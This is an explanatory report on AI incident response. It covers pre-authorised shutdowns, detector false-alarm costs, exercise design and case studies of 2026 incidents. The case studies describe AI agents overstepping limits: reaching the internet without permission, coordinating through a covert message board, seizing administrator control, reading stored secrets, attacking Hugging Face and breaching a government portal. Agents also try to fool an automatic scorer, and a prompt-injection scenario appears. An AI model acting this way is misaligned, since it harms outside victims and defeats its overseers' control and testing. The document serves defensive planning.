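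When the doubling time is half an hour, most of the improvement comes from letting staff act without a meeting, and replacing them with software adds only a little. A company that distrusts automatic shutdowns can therefore still avoid most of the damage. Automation matters much more when the doubling time is ten minutes, because staff who act on a trigger will stop the program at about 14,500 servers, while software will stop it at about 690.

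When software carries out the action, detection takes up 60 of the 61 minutes, so better monitoring helps more than a faster shutdown. TechRadar reports that detection or confirmation took weeks or months in some AI incidents of 2026.

Advisers can estimate the doubling time during an incident from two counts. If 12 servers are affected at 09:00 and 30 at 09:40, the number has grown by a factor of 2.5 in 40 minutes, which gives a doubling time of about 30 minutes. Such estimates can mislead because a count also rises when more people start looking.

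### Where the doubling model fails

No program can double for ever, because it runs out of machines to infect. If *K* machines are vulnerable and *N*₀ are affected at the start, a better formula for the number affected after *t* minutes is

*N*(*t*) = *K* ÷ (1 + (*K*/*N*₀ − 1) × 2^(−*t*/*d*))

With 20,000 vulnerable servers, this gives about 6,800 affected after five hours, well below the 10,240 in the table. After 105 minutes, it still gives 113. The simple model is therefore reliable early on, when quick action does the most good, but overestimates the damage later.

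Slammer slowed even sooner than this formula predicts. At its initial growth rate, one infected machine would have become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. After about three minutes, though, the worm's own traffic had filled many of the connections it needed to spread.

Harm spreads more slowly once most vulnerable systems have been affected. Waiting another hour then adds few new victims, and a hasty decision is more likely to make repairs harder. The executive can therefore go back to asking the advisory body questions and waiting for written answers.

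The doubling model does not describe harm that arrives all at once or grows at a steady rate. CrowdStrike's update did not pass from one customer to another. If machines had received it at an even rate, each minute would have added about 109,000 crashes from the start, and withdrawing it in half the time would have halved the total. When an agent deletes a hospital's only archive of old scans, no response is quick enough. Limiting exposure beforehand works better in such cases. If a developer gives a new model to 1 per cent of its customers for the first day, a fault that appears within that day can directly affect only those customers.

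### Taking advice before the event

If five hours is too short for a discussion, the discussion has to happen before the incident. A pre-authorised action is one that command has approved in advance, to be taken on a trigger without asking again. The advisers and the executive keep their usual roles but perform them earlier:

1. The advisory body proposes a trigger and an action. It estimates how fast the harm could grow, how often the trigger will be wrong and what the action might break.
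2. Command approves the action, limits its extent and duration, and accepts the cost of mistakes.
3. Staff or software carry out the action when the trigger appears.
4. The advisory body and command both hear about it immediately. The advisers check whether the trigger was right, while command decides whether to extend, widen or end the action.

The review should start at once because the action only buys time. An order for the company in the invented case might read:

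> If an agent in this test contacts an address not on its list, software disconnects it and every other agent running the same model in the test. The incident commander reviews the disconnection within an hour and may reverse it at any time. If nobody responds, the agents stay disconnected. This approval ends after six months, or sooner if the test changes.

The sentence about nobody responding is easy to forget. Staying disconnected is the right default for a test, but could be the wrong one for a service that hospitals use.

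Approving actions in advance can also prevent clumsy improvisation. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, slides for NIST's May workshop, Saul describes Amazon Web Services customers who improvised and did more damage than the attacker. Killing an agent corrupted the work of systems that relied on it, and returning to an older model broke services built for the newer one. He recommends working out the options beforehand and deciding who may accept the harm each could do. This advice comes from a vendor's experience with its customers, and the slides give no figures.

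The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends that software shut down the affected agent runs without waiting for a person, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

The action has to work even if the agent does not cooperate. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop does little if the agent can still use its tools. A company should therefore cut the agent's access to networks, accounts and software. According to ExecutiveGov, participants in NIST's workshop wanted more attention to containment based on what an agent is authorised to do. Cancelling an agent's permissions restricts it on every service it uses.

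### Which actions to approve in advance

The best actions to approve in advance are narrow, reversible and cheap. When an action costs little, responders need less certainty before taking it. At the earlier figures of $200,000 for an hour offline and $300 million of harm, disconnecting the copies is worthwhile even when the chance of that harm starting within the hour is below 0.1 per cent.

The table applies these criteria to some common actions. Its entries are based on reasoning alone, so a company would need to check each row against its own systems.

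| Action | Who or what starts it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect one agent | Software | A mistake loses a few minutes of work |
| Block a large outgoing transfer of model weights | Software | Staff can resume a delayed transfer but can't retrieve stolen weights |
| Pause similar agents in a test for an hour | Software | The cost is higher, but nearly all the work survives |
| Cancel a password that an agent has used | Incident commander | Other services may rely on the same password |
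| Withdraw a model from all customers | Executive, or incident commander if the executive can't be reached | Customers may have no substitute |
| Delete an agent's copies | Executive, with written advice | It destroys evidence and nobody can undo it |
| Remove an agent's program from an outsider's server | The server's owner | The company has no right to enter the server |

Blocking a transfer of weights deserves particular attention because it takes little effort and prevents an irreversible loss. The October guidance singles out copying weights as a route organisations should map and restrict.

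*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out a range of responses for models already in use, including emergency shutdown. A developer could also act without shutting the model down, for example by limiting how many requests each customer can send or switching off the feature that lets the model run code. Either would slow an attacker down while most customers continued their work.

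### Japan's framework and excessive suspension

Responders can act narrowly only if they can tell which part of a system is causing the trouble. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (Japan AISI, 2026) uses two criteria, observability and controllability, to distinguish four situations, from the ideal of having both to an "unmanaged situation" with neither.

Operators suspend more of a system than necessary mostly when they can't tell which part is causing the harm. Suppose a company's assistant answers customers' questions by searching the company's files, and one file contains private medical details. If nobody can identify that file, the company has to switch off the whole assistant to stop the leak. If the assistant records which files it used for each answer, an engineer can remove that file and keep the assistant running.

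Japan AISI therefore recommends isolating the smallest possible unit, such as one module or one connection to an outside service. It also wants operators to have a separate control channel with higher privileges, which keeps working when the AI system misbehaves.

In one of the institute's invented scenarios, a manufacturer's planning agent reads an outside report that contains hidden instructions and orders an unauthorised shipment at night. In the bad version, staff notice after the goods have left, the two suppliers of the AI system can't explain what went wrong, and the manufacturer returns to human planning. In the good version, software detects the strange command and blocks the shipment while the agent's other work continues. This reassures the manufacturer enough that it starts running the warehouse at night without staff.

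The scenario is a useful illustration but not evidence, because its good version assumes the detector is right. It does not consider a night on which the software blocks a legitimate shipment of medicine. Japan AISI describes its framework as an outline of needs and perspectives rather than a list of best practices.

The framework also proposes that software should estimate an incident's extent and learn from each response, so that it can intervene faster next time. This could work well for detection, but it conflicts with approval in advance, because software that changes its own triggers after an incident is no longer acting on the ones command approved. It would be safer for the software to suggest a new trigger and keep using the old one until the advisory body has examined the change.

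### The cost of false alarms

Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents a day, and one of them causes a real incident. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless runs will stop about 100 of them every day. If it also catches 90 per cent of real incidents, fewer than one in a hundred of its alarms will be correct. The share is this low because real incidents are so rare, and it surprises people who hear that a detector is "99 per cent accurate".

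The detector may still be worth using. If each mistaken stop costs $500 in lost work, 100 of them cost $50,000 a day. Automatic stops then save money if a real incident would otherwise cost more than about $56,000, as a break-in at a company that serves hospitals very likely would. If each mistaken stop instead interrupts a customer's work and costs $20,000, 100 of them cost $2 million a day, and a real incident would have to cost over $2.2 million. It can therefore make sense to let the detector pause an agent in a test but not withdraw a service.

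Real incidents may be rarer than this example assumes. The Lebanese news site Lebanon24, summarising an article sponsored by a security company, reports that one AI laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations. With the same 1 per cent error rate, a detector would have stopped about 235 harmless runs for each of those incidents. The incident count is second-hand and includes only incidents the laboratory found, so this ratio is only a rough estimate.

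A company can reduce mistaken stops by adding a second check before any disruptive action. Suppose the first detector pauses an agent for a few minutes while a second one examines the run. If the second detector clears 95 per cent of the false alarms and confirms 90 per cent of the real incidents, only about five harmless runs a day will face a longer stop, but the chance of catching the real incident will fall from 90 to 81 per cent. The calculation assumes that the two detectors' errors are unrelated, which is optimistic because an unusual but legitimate task could easily trigger both.

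Changing what the detector looks for may help more. SC Media's *How to Build an AI Agent Incident Response Program* describes the usual trade-off, in which narrow rules miss new kinds of failure and broad rules exhaust staff with alerts. The October guidance suggests canaries, which are traps that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. A canary could be a password that no legitimate task requires. An agent that tries to use it is very probably out of bounds, so the canary will raise few false alarms, but it won't detect an agent that never finds the password.

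Too many mistaken stops can also weaken protection, because people will try to get around controls that interrupt their work too readily, the security company Check Point warns, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*. Check Point would stop an agent immediately if an attacker had taken it over. In the more common case of an agent that pursues its task too eagerly, the company would block the dangerous step and offer a safe alternative. In its own experiments, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking alone, and the agents finished their tasks almost as often as they did without controls.

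Check Point sells security products and ran these experiments in a research setting, so independent tests would be useful. The approach seems sensible for an agent that has only proposed a forbidden step. It is less suitable after a breach, because responders don't know whether an attacker is involved or what else the agent has done. They should disconnect the agent first and decide later whether it can resume.

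### Judgement made in advance

Pre-authorisation means that people choose a response before they know the circumstances in which it will be used. An executive might approve the automatic disconnection of any agent that contacts an unlisted address. Three months later, an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new server when the server's address changes to one that isn't on the list. A person who understood the situation would let the agent finish, but the software disconnects it. Half the records are left on each server, and doctors can't find their patients' test results.

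Better rules can reduce this drawback but not remove it. The alternative, though, is more often a tired engineer with ten minutes and part of a log than a calm person who understands the situation. The executive who approved the rule had time to ask the advisers what might go wrong. The objection is strongest when the harm grows slowly enough for someone to check the situation before acting, and a plan should leave those cases to people.

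Approvals should also be for specific systems, since a rule written for test systems may be dangerous if applied to an agent that handles patients' records. Staff should be able to widen a stop on their own judgement but should need the incident commander's agreement to lift it. The executive who approved the rule should answer for the stops it causes, including the mistaken ones, so that the company cannot blame its software for a choice that a person made.

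### People who depend on the model

Stopping a model can hurt people who rely on it, and the CrowdStrike outage shows how many people a protective product can affect when it fails. An automatic stop also creates a new weakness, because an outsider who can trigger it, for example by sending the model a particular kind of message, can shut down a hospital's service without breaking into anything.

A developer can reduce the harm of suspending a model by keeping an older one ready to take over. This costs money, and the older model may have the same fault, but for many tasks a slightly worse answer is much better than none. The developer should also ask customers in advance how long they can manage without the model. It could then automatically suspend access for those who would only be inconvenienced and require a person to decide about the others.

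That division also has a drawback, because the customers who most need the model will be exposed longest to a dangerous fault that affects everyone. The person deciding should therefore be on call, have a short time limit for the decision, and know what each hospital will do if the model becomes unavailable.

### Weights that nobody can recall

Pre-authorised action offers little help with openly released weights, because there is no central system to shut down. The developer can remove the weights from its own website, but people who already have them can keep using and sharing them. A government order to the developer would not affect those copies either.

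Some useful actions remain, but other organisations have to take them. Websites that share models can remove the file, which slows new downloads. Cloud providers can disconnect customers who use the model for crime, but not criminals who run it on their own computers. Possible victims can fix the weaknesses that the model exploits, as owners of database servers could have done in the months before Slammer. Gruetzemacher distinguishes losses of control that would be extremely costly to reverse from those that would be impossible to reverse. For the impossible cases, he calls for immediate investment in resilience that would restrict what an AI could attack. The same reasoning applies to open weights, even when people are directing the model.

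For a model whose weights will be published, the most important decision comes before release. Command should ask the advisory body what the company could do if it discovered a serious flaw a month later. If the company could only warn people, the model should have to pass a stricter test than one the company can switch off. The developer could also offer the model through its own servers for several months before publishing the weights, so that it can still intervene while customers discover the early faults. This would delay independent researchers who want to examine the weights, and it would not bind a developer in another country.

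Open weights do have one advantage in an emergency. If the developer shuts down its model over a false alarm, a hospital that runs its own copy can keep using it.

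## Testing a plan against the 2026 incidents and exercises

In the summer of 2026, AI agents acted against outsiders in three incidents that later became public. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face. Agents under test at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) targeted strangers on the internet. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Planners can learn from these incidents how long each part of a response took, and where people who knew something failed to reach people who could act on it. Finding out which of the designs in the preceding sections works best would take other evidence, because none of these organisations was trying them out.

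### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, with some safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages. About 700 of them had joined an attack that lasted from 11 to 13 July.

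OpenAI had signs of trouble well before then. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI gives this sequence:

- **26 May:** Around this date, an internal team saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a hacking test and found that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
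- **5 July:** The agents' activity had knocked out the shared service. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it, took it offline and cancelled the agents' access.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on a rebuilt service.
- **8 July:** Agents reached the internet again.

Responders had known about the message board since 27 June. Yet OpenAI says that in early July the board's existence and significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Of the three cases, this one shows the clearest failure in the link between the people who understand an incident and the people who make decisions about it.

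A written question before the restart, such as "What have these agents done since May, and what would stop them doing it again?", might have helped, because someone would have had to look up the earlier alerts to answer it. But OpenAI's leaders could have had all the information available and still restarted the tests, because the agents got out the second time through a weakness that nobody had known about. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that the company missed and failed to act on several of them.

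OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's systems. Responders began stopping the hacking test at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. Meanwhile, the agents got further into those systems, and by 14:43 they had read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI has since adopted, the teams would have had to pause the activity by about 12:35. That assumes they could have quickly worked out which test to pause. OpenAI records only that it connected the alert to the hacking test later.

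On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and called Hugging Face. The company had already replaced two of those passwords and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day that its agents were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July. The companies might have made the connection on 17 July if they had compared evidence then, although it is unclear how much Hugging Face had found by that date.

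Stopping the test did not help Hugging Face, because the attack had ended six days earlier, but it did end the agents' spread through OpenAI's own systems. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. Four days later it found another version from the same family still running, just as the engineer in the invented case might overlook a fortieth copy. The two-week pause in part of its training followed in August.

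OpenAI says that its teams reported regularly to executives and that its normal safety governance covered the investigation. It does not say who approved the restart on 7 July, whether the Safety Advisory Group had advised by then, or why it took five more days to stop the research model after identifying the likely cause. The company now plans to define severity triggers and clarify who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify victims and approve a restart. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the planned remedies.

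### The AI Security Institute as operator

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a much faster response. The institute had run a hacking challenge for agents 122 times, deliberately giving them internet access. In 10 runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI found no resulting harm.

The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine by an unusual route. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour AISI had stopped every run and isolated the machines. Staff then spent days checking all 122 runs for similar behaviour.

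The people who understood the test could apparently act on what they found without consulting a separate advisory body. Stopping the test also caused little disruption, because no customers depended on it. The case therefore supports letting staff close to the system make the first, reversible decisions. It is not evidence about how to make harder decisions, such as whether to withdraw a model that hospitals use.

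An earlier strategic decision caused more of the trouble. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as they improved. A better link between advisers and command could have helped. If each acceptance of risk had expired on a set date, or when a more capable model arrived, someone would have had to ask for it again.

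An outside software maintainer also noticed a problem and publicly challenged one agent's code before AISI stopped the test. The maintainer probably had no way of knowing that a government institute was running the agent. A contact address in the agents' accounts might have brought the warning to AISI sooner.

AISI told GitHub, the platform its agents had used, before publishing its account, and contacted other affected parties. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported the disclosure on 6 August. In its public summary, AISI does not say who ordered the stop, when ministers heard, or whether they took technical advice from anyone else. Independent advice mattered because AISI, their usual adviser, had run the agents.

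### The Australian Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent entered the Medicare statistics portal on 18 June (19 June in Australia) while researching public spending on medicines. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later, or 83 counting from the Australian date. OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

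OpenAI found it during a review of past activity prompted by the Hugging Face attack. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company then took 30 days to tell anyone in the Australian government and attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

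During that month, on 1 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, and the breach did not come up. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, relaying the *Guardian*, adds that OpenAI's strategy chief later told a parliamentary hearing that the company should have informed those affected much sooner. It is unclear whether Altman knew of the breach when he met Marles. If he did, the failure was one of command. Otherwise it was one of advice, because the security team's finding had not reached him in three weeks.

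The events that followed are unusually well documented because a senator obtained almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI sent its warning at 2:42 on a Thursday morning to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, opened the warning about 36 hours later in a daily check. After a weekend, its staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber intelligence agency, and took the portal offline at 18:00.

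Services Australia rated the incident's impact as "low". Its minister's advisers were told about it on 17 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute were told on 19 September, nine days after the email. The agency's security chief was asked that day whether it had involved the institute, and replied that it had not, because it had first focused on verifying and containing a cyber incident. Officials had followed their cyber routine, as Grundy and Sadler expected, and left out the people best placed to ask whether other copies of the agent were active.

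The rating was a reasonable measure of the damage to the portal, but it was much too low as a guide to who needed to know, because a foreign company's AI agent had broken into a government system, apparently for the first time in Australia. Ministers would have heard sooner if the trigger for telling them had been based on the source of the incident rather than the harm it caused.

The minister also received an assurance that turned out to be wrong. OpenAI's email said that its review had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords. A briefing for the minister on 18 September repeated this without giving a source. Ten days later, OpenAI published a fuller account saying that the agent had retrieved credentials and internal files, as reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). If the briefing had said "OpenAI tells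 us, and we have not yet confirmed", the minister could have judged how much to rely on the assurance.

### Where the time went

The table divides each response into four delays. Detection runs from the start of the activity until the operator noticed something, and attribution runs from then until the operator knew its agents had affected an outsider. Decision runs from the first warning to action, and notification runs from attribution until the operator told the victim.

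| | Hugging Face | AISI's test | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity begins | 11 July | 25 July | 18 June |
| Detection | 8 days | 3 days | 54 days |
| Attribution | 1 day | Under an hour | None, because the review found the breach and its cause together |
| Decision | 5.5 hours to start stopping the test; 6 days to stop the model | Under an hour | 5 days 15 hours from OpenAI's email until the portal went offline |
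| Notification | Same day | Exact date unpublished | 30 days |
| Start of activity until the operator told the victim | 9 days | At most 12 days for GitHub | 84 days |

Detection took most of the time in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, and better communication between advisers and commanders would not have shortened it much. OpenAI needed monitors that could spot the activity. In the Medicare case, perfect communication inside the company could have saved at most 30 of the 84 days.

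Still, a better plan could have cut those 30 days more easily than any other delay. OpenAI could have warned Services Australia on the first day that an agent had probably entered the portal, and sent the confirmed details later. It had told Hugging Face within a day of making the connection in July, so it could act quickly. The government could also have taken less than nine days, since the agency did not need to finish validating the weakness before telling ministers about OpenAI's report.

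The table starts with the attack, which makes the Hugging Face response look better than it was. Measured from the alert of 27 June, the decision delay was about 22 days, with a break of about two days after responders took the shared service offline. The link between advice and command mattered more during those weeks than in any interval in the table. It is impossible to know whether a better link would have prevented the attack.

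### What published exercises cover

An organisation can look for such weaknesses by rehearsing an incident. In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, has developed tabletop exercises on AI failures. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides for NIST's May workshop, describes a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. In one scenario, a data scientist discovers that a tool for detecting fake videos is biased, just as officials are relying on it to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences.

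The scenario suits a study of advice and command because the data scientist has the knowledge, but someone else must decide whether to trust the video. Brennen gives no participants or results, so the slides show what In-Q-Tel thought worth rehearsing but not how people performed. The scenario also involves a tool that gives bad answers, which puts less time pressure on the players than an agent that keeps acting while they talk.

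Brennen also recommends writing a short-term containment plan before any AI system goes into use. The plan would set out what to do with the system during the weeks it may take to find the cause of a failure. Organisers of an exercise could test that plan by withholding the cause from the players until time runs out.

In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists ranked frameworks and playbooks for incident response third for cost-effectiveness among possible improvements to AI security, but did not place them among the ten most important areas. Several of the report's contributors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations. A playbook that nobody rehearses may also be worth much less than the ranking suggests.

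### Designing an exercise around advice and command

In this kind of exercise, the advisers and commanders should sit in separate rooms and communicate only through the liaison and the channels in their plan. Many exercises put everyone around one table, where the executive can hear the advisers argue, and this hides the problem the exercise should test. Two or three observers, who know what the fictional agents have done, can keep time and collect every message.

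The early signs at OpenAI would make a good half-day scenario for an AI company:

1. **09:00.** A monitor reports that agents in a test are exploring the internal network. A colleague's month-old note about agents leaving each other messages is in the company's records, but nobody mentions it.
2. **09:40.** The advisers receive logs. Most look harmless, but one adviser's log suggests that agents from separate tests are cooperating.
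3. **10:15.** The executive learns that a product launch depends on the test and asks whether it can resume by noon.
4. **10:45.** Another company announces that an unknown intruder has broken into its systems.
5. **11:15.** The advisers find a password belonging to that company. The contact list has only its public email address.

The log given to one adviser is the most useful part, because it gives that adviser good reason to hold a minority view. The observers can follow that view from the adviser to the group's written answer and then to the executive, and if it is lost, they can see at which step.

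The players should not know beforehand whether the danger is real. In a second version, the cooperation would be a harmless feature that another team had switched on, and stopping the test would interrupt an important customer's work. Without that version, players will learn that the right answer in an exercise is always to shut everything down.

| Measure | How observers record it | A poor result |
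|---|---|---|
| Time to first decision | From the first alert to the first order by someone with authority, including an order to leave the agents running | The on-call staff's advice takes effect and nobody decides |
| Dissent reaching the decision-maker | The executive writes down the advisers' strongest disagreement from memory | "They mostly thought it was harmless" |
| Lost uncertainty | Observers compare the advisers' range with the figure the executive remembers | "5% to 30%" has become "about 5%" |
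| Time to reach the victim | From the decision to warn until a person at the other company repeats the warning back | The players send an email and move on |
| Decisions returning to advisers | Each adviser writes down the latest decision and the reason for it | They know the decision but not the reason |
| Cost of a mistaken stop | Lost work and disrupted customers in the harmless version | The players stop everything in both versions |

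Speed alone is a bad target because a team can make its first decision in two minutes by ignoring its advisers. Observers should consider the time to first decision alongside the dissent measure. They should also judge each decision by what the players knew when they made it, since a sensible choice can turn out badly.

Organisations could use the same scenario to compare designs, for example by seating the advisers with the commander in half the sessions and apart in the rest. The field badly lacks this kind of evidence, but producing it would take many sessions. For example, the minority view might reach the executive in four of five sessions with one design and two of five with the other. If the designs were equally good, a gap at least that large in favour of the first would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Several companies would probably have to run the same exercise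 and pool their results.

A much simpler test needs no scenario. An organisation can send a realistic warning to its own public security mailbox before dawn on a Thursday, clearly marked as a drill inside the message, and time how long it takes to reach a senior decision-maker. At Services Australia in September, a warning took about a week to get that far.

### Who should investigate afterwards

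Observers see everything in an exercise, but someone has to reconstruct a real incident afterwards. Because the operator has a conflict of interest, an outsider should at least check its account. How much the outsider can find depends on the terms of the review.

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admit they worried that a difficult investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. This worry affected some of their judgements about drafting and redaction, but they stand by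 their findings.

OpenAI's report describes agents that were looking for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The difference matters in practice because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent trying to fool the scorer.

But OpenAI's response was outside their remit, so they could not examine why the on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June or who approved the restart. METR has since argued for independent investigations into root causes. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data. An inquiry into advice and command would also need decision records, messages between responders and executives, and drafts of any technical advice.

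AISI intends to have METR review AISI's own incident too. This is better than relying on the institute's account, but it shows how few organisations can do the work. METR says it depends on good relationships with AI companies, which puts it in an awkward position as an investigator that needs to be invited back.

Australia's government conducted its own review of the Medicare incident. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the prime minister's department ran the review with several agencies, including Services Australia, whose handling of the email was part of the incident. The government accepted and published all 18 recommendations but did not release the findings, so outsiders can't tell whether the reviewers thought nine days was too long to wait before telling the prime minister.

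The police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

A better arrangement could be modelled on aviation, where many countries have a permanent body that investigates accidents independently of the airline and the regulator, and looks for causes rather than someone to punish. A similar body for AI could obtain company records by law, publish the basic facts within weeks and take longer over the causes. It would have trouble hiring enough experts, and companies would object to showing it their most valuable secrets. Staff might also say little if prosecutors could use what they said, so the law would have to limit that use.

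Until such a body exists, a company can agree terms with an outside investigator before an incident. The terms should cover the company's decisions as well as its model's behaviour, and let the investigator publish any disagreement about redactions.

### The victims' side

The Mitiga co-founder who criticised the US guidance of October 2026 for its definition of a control incident also makes a broader complaint in TechRadar, that the guidance addresses organisations that train or test agents, while the victims were doing neither. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four AI developers disclosed between July and October, about half of which reached an outside party. His company sells security services to potential victims, so he has an interest in this argument, but the three incidents support much of it.

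Victims hold evidence that developers need. OpenAI recognised that its agents were involved in the July attack only after comparing findings with Hugging Face. Hugging Face published a very detailed technical timeline on 28 July (Willison, 2026), four weeks before OpenAI published its own technical report.

That evidence can disappear if the warning comes late. The Mitiga co-founder says organisations typically keep their audit logs for about 90 days. If Services Australia had followed that practice, it would have had six days left to save its records of 18 June. By his account, Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, which would have been too late to save logs kept for 90 days.

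He also notes that the guidance tells developers to cancel only the passwords and permissions under their own control. The victim has to cancel the rest and search its systems for anything the agent left behind, with less help from the guidance. This is a fair criticism of what the guidance covers but a weaker one of the people who wrote it, because they do tell developers to notify victims and plan to address agents in wider use later.

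In the Medicare case, OpenAI and Services Australia both made notification harder than it needed to be. The agency had cyber analysts working around the clock, but OpenAI wrote to a mailbox that staff checked once a day. Australia's planned national standards for AI will set out how companies must notify the government, according to HeadTopics, and companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. The government has not yet said how quickly companies must report.

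Without waiting for those rules, potential victims can publish a telephone number that reaches someone with authority to disconnect a system, and can treat a developer's warning as urgent before verifying it. A developer that gets no reply within an hour should call the country's cyber agency, and keep calling until a person confirms that they understand the warning.
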